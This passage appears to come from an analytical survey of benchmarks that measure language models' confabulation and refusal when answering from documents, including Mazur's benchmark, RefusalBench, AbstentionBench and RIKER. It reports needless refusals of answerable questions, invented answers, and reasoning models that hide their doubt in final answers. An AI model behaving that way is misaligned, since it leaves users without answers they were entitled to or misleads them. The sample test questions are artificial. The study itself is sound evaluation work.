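| Version of GPT-4o | Confabulation rate | Non-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 22.3% | 8.4% |
| November 2024 | 26.2% | 8.2% |
| February 2025 | 26.7% | 6.5% |
| March 2025 | 38.1% | 3.5% |

The March version of GPT-4o declined fewer than half as many answerable questions as the August version, but confabulated on about 32 more of the unanswerable ones. If a company had tested GPT-4o on its own documents in 2024, its results could have been badly out of date a few months later, even though the product's name hadn't changed.

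Mazur also concluded that reasoning appears to help. The clearest support comes from two models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2025, its reasoning model, R1, had a confabulation rate of 17.3% and a non-response rate of 8.0%, compared with 24.3% and 14.2% for its ordinary model, V3. R1 was better on both, so it wasn't just declining to answer more often. The evidence from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less clear, because reasoning cut its confabulation rate from 25.2% to 7.9% but raised its non-response rate from 14.3% to 21.5%. Some of the gain may therefore come from declining to answer more often. OpenAI's o3-mini confabulated slightly more at its high reasoning setting (30.7%) than at its medium one (27.2%).

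### How much 201 questions can settle

With so few questions, luck affects the scores. If a model confabulates on a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true rate is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 10% on 201 questions, the square root is 0.021, so the interval runs from 5.9% to 14.1%. The Wilson interval, which works better for low rates, runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. A measured 10% is therefore consistent with a true rate of roughly 6% to 15%. Narrowing the interval to 1 point on either side would take about 3,500 questions, and a person would have to check each one.

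The non-response rate is more precise because it is based on 2,612 questions, and GPT-5's has a margin of about 1 point. But half of the combined score comes from the small set, so GPT-5's average of 10.34 has a margin of about 2.2 points. The averages of the next nine models all fall within that margin, which leaves the order of the top ten mostly unsettled.

Since all the models answer the same questions, comparing two of them question by question can reveal more than comparing their intervals. GPT-5 confabulated on about 22 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 8. They are hardest to tell apart if they never failed on the same question, which would leave 30 questions on which exactly one of them failed. Even then, if the two models were equally prone to confabulate, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen less than 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But Claude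 Sonnet 4 with reasoning confabulated on 5 questions, and the difference between 5 and Gemini's 8 would not be convincing however their failures overlapped. If five of the 201 questions have answers that the checker missed, Claude's whole confabulation rate could come from correct replies.

These calculations treat the questions as a random sample of misleading questions, which they aren't. Several may come from the same article, which would make the true margins wider. The choice of articles and questions also affects the results a great deal. In February 2025 Mazur added 17 questions based on articles from that January and February, and GPT-4o's overall rate rose from 18.4% to 22.3%. Those percentages correspond to confabulations on 34 of the 185 older questions and 11 of the 17 new ones. OpenAI's o1 confabulated on only 3 of the new ones. The difference between GPT-4o's rates on the old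 and new questions is unlikely to be luck, so the new ones were probably harder for it, and its overall rate would be much higher if the whole set resembled them.

### Questions that had already fooled a model

Mazur kept only questions that had fooled at least one model, which raises the rates. Suppose that one in five unanswerable questions fooled at least one of the models he tried. He would have discarded the other four, which all those models handled correctly. A model from that group with a rate of 18% on the benchmark would have a rate of less than 4% on the full set of questions. Mazur warns that the benchmark doesn't show a typical hallucination rate. In a Hacker News discussion of another benchmark with a similar selection rule, he told readers that they "shouldn't use the rate as an indicator".

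The rule may also distort comparisons between old and new models, which Mazur doesn't mention. Every failure by the models he used to select the questions counted, provided the question passed the human check. A question that none of them failed but GPT-5 would have never entered the set. GPT-5 may therefore look better relative to the older models than it would on questions not selected this way. He could test this by selecting a new set with newer models and running the old ones on it.

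The benchmark seems to have stopped. The last entry in its change log records the addition of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In May 2026, MeshKore's *confabulations* (2026), a software directory's entry for the repository, still gave that date for its last activity. Running newer models on the same questions would not be a fair continuation, because they could have trained on the articles, which date from 2024 and early 2025, and on the checked questions and answers, which are in the repository. They could therefore have learned which questions to refuse.

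## Counting refusals: RefusalBench and the scoring of non-response

A model that declines every question never hallucinates, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without a count of refusals. Vectara's leaderboard publishes an answer rate beside each hallucination rate, and FACTS Grounding disqualifies evasive responses. Mazur averages the confabulation rate and the non-response rate. Any such average depends on an assumption about how bad a needless refusal is compared with an invented answer.

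### How many needless refusals a confabulation is worth

Under an equal-weight average, a model that always answers scores 50, because it confabulates on 100% of the unanswerable questions and declines 0% of the answerable ones. A model that never answers also scores 50, as does one that refuses at random, whatever its refusal rate. An average well below 50 shows that a model can tell the two kinds of question apart to some extent, but two models with the same average can behave very differently.

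Suppose that 5% of the questions real users ask are unanswerable, so that 10,000 questions include 500 unanswerable and 9,500 answerable ones. Model D confabulates on 5% of the unanswerable questions and declines 20% of the answerable ones. Model E confabulates on 20% of the unanswerable questions and declines 5% of the answerable ones. The average of the two error rates is 12.5% for both models.

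| Model | Confabulations | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| D | 25 | 1,900 |
| E | 100 | 475 |

E confabulates 75 more times but refuses needlessly 1,425 fewer times. Since 1,425 / 75 = 19, E's errors do less total harm if a confabulation is less than 19 times as harmful as a needless refusal.

More generally, let $u$ be the share of questions that are unanswerable, $c$ the confabulation rate, $n$ the non-response rate, and $k$ the cost of one confabulation measured in needless refusals. The average cost per question is

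$$u\,k\,c + (1-u)\,n.$$

Weighting the two rates equally is right only when $k = (1-u)/u$, which is 19 if 5% of questions are unanswerable and 1 if half are. Equal weights are therefore a strong assumption about how harmful an invented answer is relative to a needless refusal. A lawyer checking a contract might accept 19 needless refusals to avoid one invented clause, but someone looking up a setting in a printer manual probably wouldn't.

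The same calculation applies to two models from Mazur's ranking, Claude Opus 4.1 (4.0% confabulation, 33.1% non-response) and o3 (24.8% confabulation, 4.0% non-response). If those rates held for ordinary questions, of which 5% were unanswerable, o3 would be the better choice unless a confabulation was more than about 27 times as harmful as a needless refusal. Mazur chose difficult questions on purpose, so the figure for ordinary questions could be quite different.

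How much refusals count toward a score sometimes depends on the quality of the search. *BERAG* (2026), a study of questions about images, accepts only a refusal as correct when the search has missed the right document, and only a correct answer when the search has found it. A system that always refuses therefore gets a score equal to the search's failure rate, which is 40% if the search finds the right document 60% of the time.

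### Penalising wrong answers

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule a model maximizes its expected score by never declining, because any guess might be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a large part of why hallucinations persist, since developers tune their models to do well on such tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

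Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, which some national exams already use. The instructions for each question state a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. So answering pays only above confidence $t$.

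For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% confident expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% confident expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline. (The paper prints this penalty as 2, apparently by mistake, because a penalty of 2 goes with a threshold of two-thirds.)

The rule also explains the penalty of 19 in the earlier example. Model E answers 1,500 more questions than model D, and 1,425 of those, or 95%, have an answer in the document. If E reads the document correctly, its extra answers raise its total score at any threshold below 95%, and the penalty at 95% is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

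Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the instructions so that one model can adapt to any penalty for wrong answers. Without a stated threshold, higher penalties favor more cautious models, so whoever sets the penalty in effect chooses the winner. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which depends on the user, and they settle for somewhat arbitrary thresholds. They also point out that a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

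### How RefusalBench makes questions unanswerable

To measure both kinds of error, a benchmark needs answerable and unanswerable questions that are otherwise alike. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with questions that leading models had answered correctly, then used language models to introduce one flaw into the document or the question. There are six types of flaw, illustrated here with the Halden Bridge.

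| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The document says, "The county wrote to the railway before it rejected the repairs." Who rejected them? |
| Contradiction | One sentence says that the bridge opened in 1931 and another says 1934. When did it open? |
| Missing information | The document no longer gives the year. When did the bridge open? |
| False premise | Why did the county demolish the bridge? |
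| Wrong level of detail | The document gives the traffic on two days. What was the daily average for the year? |
| Opinion or prediction | Is the bridge beautiful? |

Each flaw comes in three strengths. At the lowest, the question still has an answer and the model should give it. For example, a passage puts a lake's area at about 100 km² in one place and 98 km² in another, and the question is whether the lake is larger than 90 km². At the medium and high strengths, the model should refuse. Muhamed and colleagues wrote 176 instructions for introducing the flaws, about ten for each combination of flaw and strength.

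They built two sets:

- The single-document set has 1,600 items made from 100 questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, each with a Wikipedia passage.
- The multi-document set has 1,506 items made from 100 questions in GaRAGe, a 2025 benchmark by Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues. Each item has ten passages, of which at most five are relevant.

Four models each wrote altered versions, and all four then checked every version. Muhamed and colleagues kept only the versions that all four approved. This strictness was justified because, on the single-document set, models approved 91.0% of their own versions but 82.1% of the others', and their verdicts agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

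One human expert then checked 180 items from each set and passed 93.1% of the single-document sample and 88.3% of the multi-document one. Items with ambiguity had the lowest pass rate, and some of the published examples suggest why. In one, the passage reads "The old man the boats", the question is who manned the boats, and the expected response is a refusal. The sentence is hard to parse, but it has only one grammatical reading, in which old people man the boats. Another passage reads "The dog the cat the rat bit chased ran away", and the question is what the dog did. The correct answer is that it ran away. A model that read passages like these correctly and answered the questions would be marked wrong.

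Muhamed and colleagues argue that their procedure will outlast fixed benchmarks, which models can memorise, because anyone can rerun it on new documents. The whole project cost less than $10,000 in computing. But only people who generate new items get this advantage. The two published sets are as fixed as SQuAD 2.0, and the Wikipedia questions were already public, so models' memory of them can distort the scores, as in FaithEval.

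### Needless and missed refusals

Muhamed and colleagues call the non-response rate the "false refusal rate". Their "missed refusal rate" is close to a confabulation rate but slightly broader, because it also counts some answers that appear in the document. For example, if a document gives two opening years and the model picks one, that counts as a missed refusal. The results are from tests on the single-document set in June and July 2025.

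| Model | Needless refusals | Missed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 32–42% | about 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

Models that rarely answered when they should have refused tended to refuse needlessly more often, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates. Muhamed and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off. The correlation suggests that the models differ mainly in how readily they answer, but it doesn't rule out a model that reads better and makes fewer errors of both kinds.

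The choice between GPT-4o and o4-mini depends heavily on how many questions are unanswerable. Two-thirds of the questions in this set should be refused, and GPT-4o is better here if a missed refusal is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a needless one. If only 5% of questions should be refused and the models' error rates stayed the same, a missed refusal would have to be about 50 times as bad for GPT-4o to be better.

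In RefusalBench, every answerable item contains a mild flaw, and the prompt describes six reasons to refuse, with an example of each, so GPT-4o's 62.8% doesn't measure how often it declines ordinary questions. In Mazur's benchmark, the same August 2024 version declined only 8.4% of answerable questions and confabulated on 22.3% of unanswerable ones. A model's balance between refusing answerable questions and answering unanswerable ones therefore depends a great deal on the prompt and the questions. A company choosing a model would learn more by running its own prompt on its own documents.

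The multi-document set shows that grading only the answers a model gives can be misleading. Muhamed and colleagues counted an answer as good if it addressed the question and the relevant passages supported every claim in it. By this measure GPT-4o came first, with 95.9% of its answers good. But it answered only 49 of the answerable questions, so it gave about 47 good answers. Amazon's Nova Premier answered 357. Even at 83.4%, the lowest score of any model, it would have given nearly 300 good answers. But it also answered 53.7% of the questions it should have refused.

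### Refusing for the right reason

In RefusalBench's headline result, no model exceeded 50% "refusal accuracy" on the multi-document set. The best, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. On the single-document set, the best was Claude Sonnet 4, with 73.0%. A refusal counts as accurate only if the model also replies with the listed code for the right reason, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the model failed to refuse. GPT-4o, for example, refused nearly everything in the multi-document set but had a refusal accuracy of only 39.9%.

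Models often gave missing information as their reason for refusing when the intended reason was different. When the intended reason was the wrong level of detail, the best score on the single-document set was 31.1%. Muhamed and colleagues take this as a sign that models understand only shallowly what is wrong with a document. Some of these errors may come from overlapping categories. One of their examples asks for the average salary at a company when the document gives the salaries of two employees out of fifty. The expected reason is the wrong level of detail, but the other 48 salaries are also missing. Either refusal would serve a user well. The right reason matters more when it tells the user what to do next, such as rewording an ambiguous question.

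The requirement also affects the combined score, which averages accuracy on answerable and unanswerable items. A model that answered every question could score up to 50 on the single-document set. A model that always refused and always gave missing information as the reason would score about 8, because that reason is correct for only a sixth of the unanswerable items. These two extremes tie under Mazur's average but can score very differently here.

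Muhamed and colleagues also asked models how confident they were. The models reported the highest level of confidence, 90–100%, for between 73% and 99% of responses. At that level, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 40.6%. Under the penalty rule with $t = 0.75$, an answer with a 68.5% chance of being right loses 0.26 points on average, but a model that acted on its stated confidence would still give it. A penalty rule can reward a model for declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong, but most of these models would first need to learn to estimate how likely that is.

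### Reasoning models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that models that reason before answering abstain less often on unanswerable questions, although reasoning might be expected to help. They combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, concern documents, while others ask about unsolved problems, moral dilemmas or mathematical puzzles with missing information. To isolate the effect of reasoning, they compared two ordinary models with the reasoning models that developers made by training them further. "Abstention recall" is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, so higher is better.

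| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from it | 80% | 43% |

The reasoning versions answered slightly more questions correctly but abstained 24 percentage points less often on average. In mathematics, they often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning expressed doubt, but their final answers omitted it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem can't be solved but don't state this.

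Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training is the cause, because it rewards a model for reaching a checkable answer and gives it little reason to decline. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring. The Tülu 3 models allowed a more direct test because their developers published a version from each stage of training. The stage with checkable rewards lowered average abstention recall by only 1 or 2 points, so it can't explain a 24-point drop by itself.

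Evidence from questions about documents is less discouraging. In Mazur's benchmark, DeepSeek's R1 did better than its ordinary V3 model on both error rates. Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, and its refusal accuracy changed by less than 1 point. The large drop in AbstentionBench comes from two open-weight models of early 2025. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. The AbstentionBench drop is therefore a good reason to test a reasoning model's refusals separately from its accuracy, but it is weak evidence that reasoning in general makes models less faithful to documents.

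Larger models did not abstain noticeably more either. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. But in RefusalBench, the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family had about three times the refusal accuracy of the 8-billion one. RefusalBench's codes may explain the difference, since a larger model is probably better at choosing among six reasons even if it is no better at noticing that something is wrong.

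### When the passages fall short

The most common reason to refuse in practice is probably that the search found related passages that do not contain the answer. GaRAGe includes such questions and tests whether models decline them. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which covers abstention among other skills needed to answer from retrieved passages, reports that no model exceeded 90% accuracy overall. An overall score can hide poor handling of refusals, because good results on the other skills can offset it.

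Joren and colleagues found that supplying documents made models less likely to decline to answer. They sorted responses into correct, abstained and hallucinated, which avoids treating a refusal as either a success or a failure. But because they compared answers with a reference, a right answer that the model learned in training counts as correct even when it is missing from the passages. By the standard of faithfulness, that response is a confabulation.

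A passage can also contain a wrong answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models on the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing or misleading passages. When explicitly told to abstain where appropriate, the models reliably declined if the evidence was missing but answered 41.6% of the questions that came with misleading passages. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the wrong name planted in the passage. Repeating that name is strictly faithful, since the passage supports it, and is a failure only if the model's job includes judging whether its sources are right.

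Setiawan also tried to fix the problem with a check for conflicts, which cut the rate from 41.6% to 13.3% but discarded many correct answers. Reporting only the lower rate would have made the check look like a clear improvement.

### How a grader recognises a refusal

All these rates depend on sorting responses into answers and refusals, which is simplest when the model must use a fixed form of words. Under the RefusalBench prompt, a model must refuse by giving only one of the codes. For the single-document set, Claude Sonnet 4 checks each response for a code, even one surrounded by other text. Grading errors are therefore unlikely, but the test measures how well a model follows the format as well as its judgement. The best reply to the question about the demolished bridge corrects the mistake and mentions the closure to lorries, but it contains no code, so the grader could easily classify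 it as an attempt to answer.

Without codes, the simplest method is to search for set phrases, as FaithEval does. Other researchers have measured how similar a response is to a list of typical refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected this similarity measure because models can abstain in too many ways, for instance by asking what the user meant, correcting a false assumption or answering each reading of an ambiguous question. They instead used a judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, and told it to count all of these as abstentions, including responses that correct the question and then answer the corrected version.

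To test the Llama judge, they labelled 300 responses by hand, used half to improve it and kept the other half for the final check. It agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. It identified 83% of the abstentions, and its other scores imply that it mislabelled roughly 9% of the other responses as abstentions. They also tried GPT-4o as a judge, and it labelled fewer responses as abstentions. Those labels were correct 96% of the time, compared with 86% for Llama, but GPT-4o identified only 77% of the abstentions.

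Errors of this size shrink the measured differences between models. If one model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and another on 40%, grading by Llama would give rates of about 68% and 39%, reducing the gap from 40 points to about 30. The effect of reasoning in AbstentionBench could therefore be larger than it appears. But this assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all models, and Kirichenko and colleagues checked its accuracy only on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

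Another weakness of the judge's prompt is that it includes the label saying whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relies on this label will find abstentions when the model should have abstained and miss them when it should have answered, which makes every model look better. Kirichenko and colleagues report that models rarely abstained when they shouldn't have, but a judge given the label may miss those cases. They could test this by regrading the same responses without the label in the prompt.

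## RIKER: documents generated from known facts

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) describes RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), which JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI designed. A program invents the facts first and builds the documents from them, so it has a record of what each document contains and leaves out. Nobody has to confirm that answers are missing, which someone normally has to do for tests with unanswerable questions. Fixed rules then score the replies, instead of the person or judge model that such tests normally need.

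### A toy version

Suppose the program has filled a database with three leases.

| Landlord | Tenant | Start | End | Monthly rent | Pet deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere Properties | Ada Finch | 1 March 2023 | 28 February 2025 | $1,400 | $300 |
| Mere Properties | Tom Okafor | 1 June 2023 | 31 May 2024 | $1,150 | (blank) |
| Eastwick Homes | Lena Brandt | 1 January 2024 | 31 December 2024 | $1,600 | $250 |

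It then fills in a template for each row. The second row might become this document:

> This lease is between Mere Properties (the Landlord) and Tom Okafor (the Tenant). It begins on 1 June 2023 and ends on 31 May 2024. The Tenant shall pay a monthly rent of $1,150.

The template has an optional clause about pets, which the program omits here because the field is blank. The same database supplies questions and their answers.

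| Question | Correct reply |
|---|---|
| What is the monthly rent in Tom Okafor's lease with Mere Properties? | 1,150 |
| What is the monthly rent in Clara Voss's lease with Mere Properties? | Unknown |
| What is the pet deposit in Tom Okafor's lease? | N/A |

Clara Voss is on the program's list of names, but the program didn't use that name in any document, so nobody has to read the leases to confirm that she doesn't appear in them.

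The documents are commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The program draws names for all three from shared lists, so the agent who arranged a lease can also be the subject of an evaluation. This allows questions that span several documents. The templates vary in tone, section order and stock phrases, and no language model writes any of the text.

As with RepLiQA's newly written documents, a model can't have learned these facts in training. RIKER also has the advantage that its program can generate a new set of documents if one leaks. Roig tested four models on four sets to see whether a new set gives the same results. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy stayed between 82.9% and 84.4%, while the weakest model, IBM's Granite 4 Small, ranged from 33.8% to 39.9%. New documents stop a model from memorising answers, but a developer could still generate thousands of similar leases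 and train a model on the format.

### Twelve levels of question

| Level | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a stated fact | What is the monthly rent? |
| 2 | Make a small inference | How long does the lease last? |
| 3 | Find a fact in an optional section | What is the pet deposit? |
| 4 | Combine several conditions | Who is the agent for the lease between these two parties that starts on this date? |
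| 5 | Count | How many leases does Mere Properties have? |
| 6 | Add or average | What is the total monthly rent across all leases? |
| 7 | Compare | Which landlord has more leases? |
| 8 | List | Who are Mere Properties' tenants? |
| 9 | Link facts | When does Mere Properties' most recent lease end? |
| 10 | Reason about dates | How many leases were active in the third quarter of 2024? |
| 11 | Notice a missing person or company | What is the rent in Clara Voss's lease? |
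| 12 | Notice a missing detail | What is the pet deposit in Tom Okafor's lease? |

*Grounding* is accuracy on levels 1 to 4, where the answer is in a single document. *Aggregation* is accuracy on levels 5 to 10, where the answer draws on several documents. *Fabrication* is the error rate on the probe levels, 11 and 12. Roig excludes aggregation from the hallucination measures because a wrong total may come from a missed document or bad arithmetic.

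The fabrication rate is close to a confabulation rate, but it seems to count every failed probe as a fabrication. In the original paper's results, the share of probes a model handled correctly and its hallucination rate always add up to 100%, so a garbled reply would count as an invented answer. RIKER also has no separate non-response rate, so declining an answerable question lowers a model's grounding score as much as a wrong answer does.

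### How the rules read a reply

Roig gives each question one of four scoring types. Names and yes-or-no answers must match exactly. For numbers, the rule extracts the figure and allows differences in formatting. For lists, it ignores order. The fourth type accepts known equivalent forms of an answer. Instructions such as "Reply with only the number" keep replies short enough for these rules to work.

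The correct reply to the probes is "Unknown" for level 11 and "N/A" for level 12, "or equivalent". Roig doesn't list the equivalents, and the grade can depend on them. A model that gives Tom Okafor's pet deposit as "$0" may have reasonably inferred this from the lease having no pet clause, but a strict rule would count the answer as a fabrication. "Unknown" would be a good reply to the same question, but it might not match "N/A". If a model replies, "There is no lease for Clara Voss, but Tom Okafor pays $1,150", a rule that extracts numbers could count the figure as an answer.

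Fixed rules are consistent, but they can repeat the same mistake, and neither of Roig's papers compares the rules' verdicts with human ones. The rules must recognise well-formed refusals, because the best models fail very few probes. Misreadings would therefore mostly inflate the failure rates of models that follow format instructions poorly, which are often the smaller ones.

### Longer prompts

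In March 2026, Roig published a much larger study of 35 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. He put the whole document set into the prompt, at lengths of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. He tried four temperature settings and ran each configuration eight times. The study processed 172 billion tokens in total.

The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature and on any hardware. A dash means Roig didn't test the model at that length.

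| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.37% | 12.43% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | – |

The median model fabricated on about 25% of the probes at 32K. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.19%, but this figure is less precise than one would expect from the number of runs. The published percentages fit a set of 126 probes asked eight times each, which would make 1.19% equal to 12 replies out of 1,008. Those 12 could come from only two questions. If the repeats added no information, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 0.3% to 5%. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also makes a model's rate look lower. At temperature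 0, GLM 4.5's rate was 1.59% on Nvidia hardware and 1.88% on AMD hardware.

Only 11 models were tested at 200K, and all of them had fabrication rates above 10%. The five models with the lowest rates at 32K could not be tested at 200K because they didn't support prompts that long.

For most models, prompt length appears to have a more modest effect on fabrication than Roig implies when he calls it the strongest driver of increased fabrication. Between 32K and 128K, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of 26 models and fell for seven, with a median rise of about 4 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points. Longer prompts therefore reduced the models' ability to find and combine facts more than their ability to notice that a fact was missing. The effect on fabrication was larger at 200K, where all 11 models fabricated more than at 32K, by a median of about 10 points.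 GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to 70%.

Some of these changes may come from the questions, because each length had its own documents and probes. In the original study, Qwen3 Next fabricated on 40.9% of the probes at 32K but only 9.6% at 128K. Roig attributed the difference to the small number of probes at 32K. The March study used more, and the 32K rate was 7.04%. He also gave ten models four sets of 150 probes. GLM 4.5's rate ranged from 1.2% to 2.7% across the sets, but Qwen3 235B's ranged from 11.2% to 18.5%. A cleaner test of length would keep the same questions and add irrelevant documents to the prompt.

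The software that runs a model can also affect how often it fabricates. At 32K and temperature 0, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 14.38% of the probes when run on AMD hardware and 6.35% when run on Nvidia hardware. Roig suspects that the AMD servers had an older version of the software. Hardware made little difference for the other models.

### Temperature

*Temperature* controls how random a model's choice of each next token is. At 0, the model always takes the most probable token. Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 across 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware, and a temperature above 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of them. He disputes the common advice to use a temperature of 0 for factual work.

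That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the four settings were above 0. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would come first about 75% of the time. Temperature 0 came first in 47% of the combinations, nearly twice the 25% expected by chance, and gave the best overall accuracy in 60%. The differences were usually small, but they give no good reason to raise the temperature to reduce fabrication.

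A better reason to use a temperature above 0 is that, at 0, a model that starts repeating itself may never stop, because the most probable next token keeps continuing the pattern. With 128K prompts, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the length limit in 14.05% of its replies at temperature 0 and 2.05% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200K, the figures were 2.59% and 0.05%.

These loops have little effect on fabrication rates, since nearly all of them in the original study occurred on aggregation questions. Reducing them doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. When Roig raised GLM 4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1 at 200K, loops fell from 184 to 4, but accuracy dropped from 37% to 27%.

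### Finding facts without inventing them

A model with high overall accuracy can still fabricate often. At 32K and temperature 0 on Nvidia hardware, Qwen3 235B had an overall accuracy of about 89% but fabricated on about 23% of the probes. The published scores imply that about a third of the questions were probes, in which case fabrication accounts for nearly three-quarters of the model's errors. In its best configuration, the model found the answer 96% of the time when a document contained it.

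Two other models had similar grounding scores at 32K but very different fabrication rates. GLM 4.5 Air had a grounding score of 91.47% and a fabrication rate of 3.37%, while Llama 3.1 70B had 90.18% and 49.50%. GLM 4.5 Air didn't achieve its low rate by refusing everything, since it declined nearly 97% of the unanswerable questions but fewer than 9% of the answerable ones, even if all its grounding errors were refusals. The two models would score about equally on a test that included only answerable questions.

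Across the 35 models, the correlation between grounding and fabrication at 32K is about −0.7, so models that are better at finding facts usually invent fewer of them. Roig concludes that grounding and resistance to fabrication are distinct, which seems right, but calling them "weakly correlated" understates the relationship.

He also suggests that resistance to fabrication comes from training, because a model's family predicts it better than its size does. The evidence is mixed. At 32K, fabrication rates ranged from 7% to 57% in the Qwen3 family and from 27% to 50% among the three Llama 3.1 models. The study didn't compare models that differed only in their training.

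### Results from June 2026

The finding that every model exceeds 10% at 200K no longer holds for newer models. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) reports results for 91 models and variants, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which are not open-weight. Of the 54 tested at 200K, 18 failed fewer than 10% of the probes. The rates below are the shares of probes each model failed.

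| Model | 32K | 200K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B (reasoning) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 (reasoning) | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| GLM 4.6 | 8.3% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B (reasoning) | 28.4% | 32.7% |

Fabrication is avoidable even with long prompts, but finding facts and not inventing them remain separate abilities in newer models. Qwen3.6 27B with reasoning had the highest score on single-document questions at 32K (99.7%) but failed more than a quarter of the probes.

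Reasoning usually reduced failures on the probes. At 32K, GPT-5.4 failed 15.9% of them without reasoning and 1.6% with it, while its single-document accuracy barely changed (98.4% and 97.1%). The failure rate of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super fell from 69.9% to 2.0%. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3.6 27B, which failed 14.4% of the probes without reasoning and 28.4% with it. AbstentionBench found the opposite pattern, with reasoning models abstaining less.

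Lewis isn't an independent check on Roig because he works for Signal65, an analysis firm that produced the report in partnership with Kamiwaza and supplied much of the computing hardware for Roig's studies. No group independent of the two companies appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism. Lewis's results don't cover Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

An outside check would be useful, because Roig is the sole author of both papers and they contain slips. The original paper, for example, gives GLM 4.6's accuracy at 200K as 34.3% in the results and 26.6% in the discussion. Roig discloses that generative AI drafted most of the text and made the tables, and that people then reviewed them. He has promised to release the documents, questions and raw replies, which would let others recalculate the scores.

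### Missing names and misleading questions

RIKER's documents are all in English and are tidier than most real ones, with no scanning errors or contradictions and little specialist jargon. Roig accepts that a good score doesn't guarantee good performance on real documents, but argues that a system which can't extract known facts from synthetic documents will fail on real ones. His argument seems plausible for grounding but less certain for fabrication, because a model that ignores an unusual format instruction might still tell a real user plainly that the answer is missing.

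The probes also differ from the misleading questions in Mazur's benchmark. A model can reject the question about Clara Voss because her name appears nowhere. To reject "Why did the county demolish the bridge?", it has to detect that a document about the bridge mentions no demolition. RIKER's probes should therefore be easier, but their prompts contain many similar leases, any of which could supply a plausible rent. Questions about missing details may be harder than questions about missing names, but the published fabrication rates combine the two.

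Four models appear in both Mazur's results and Lewis's.

| Model | Misleading questions (Mazur) | RIKER probes at 32K (Lewis) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 14.4% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.8% | 44.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.2% | 30.9% |

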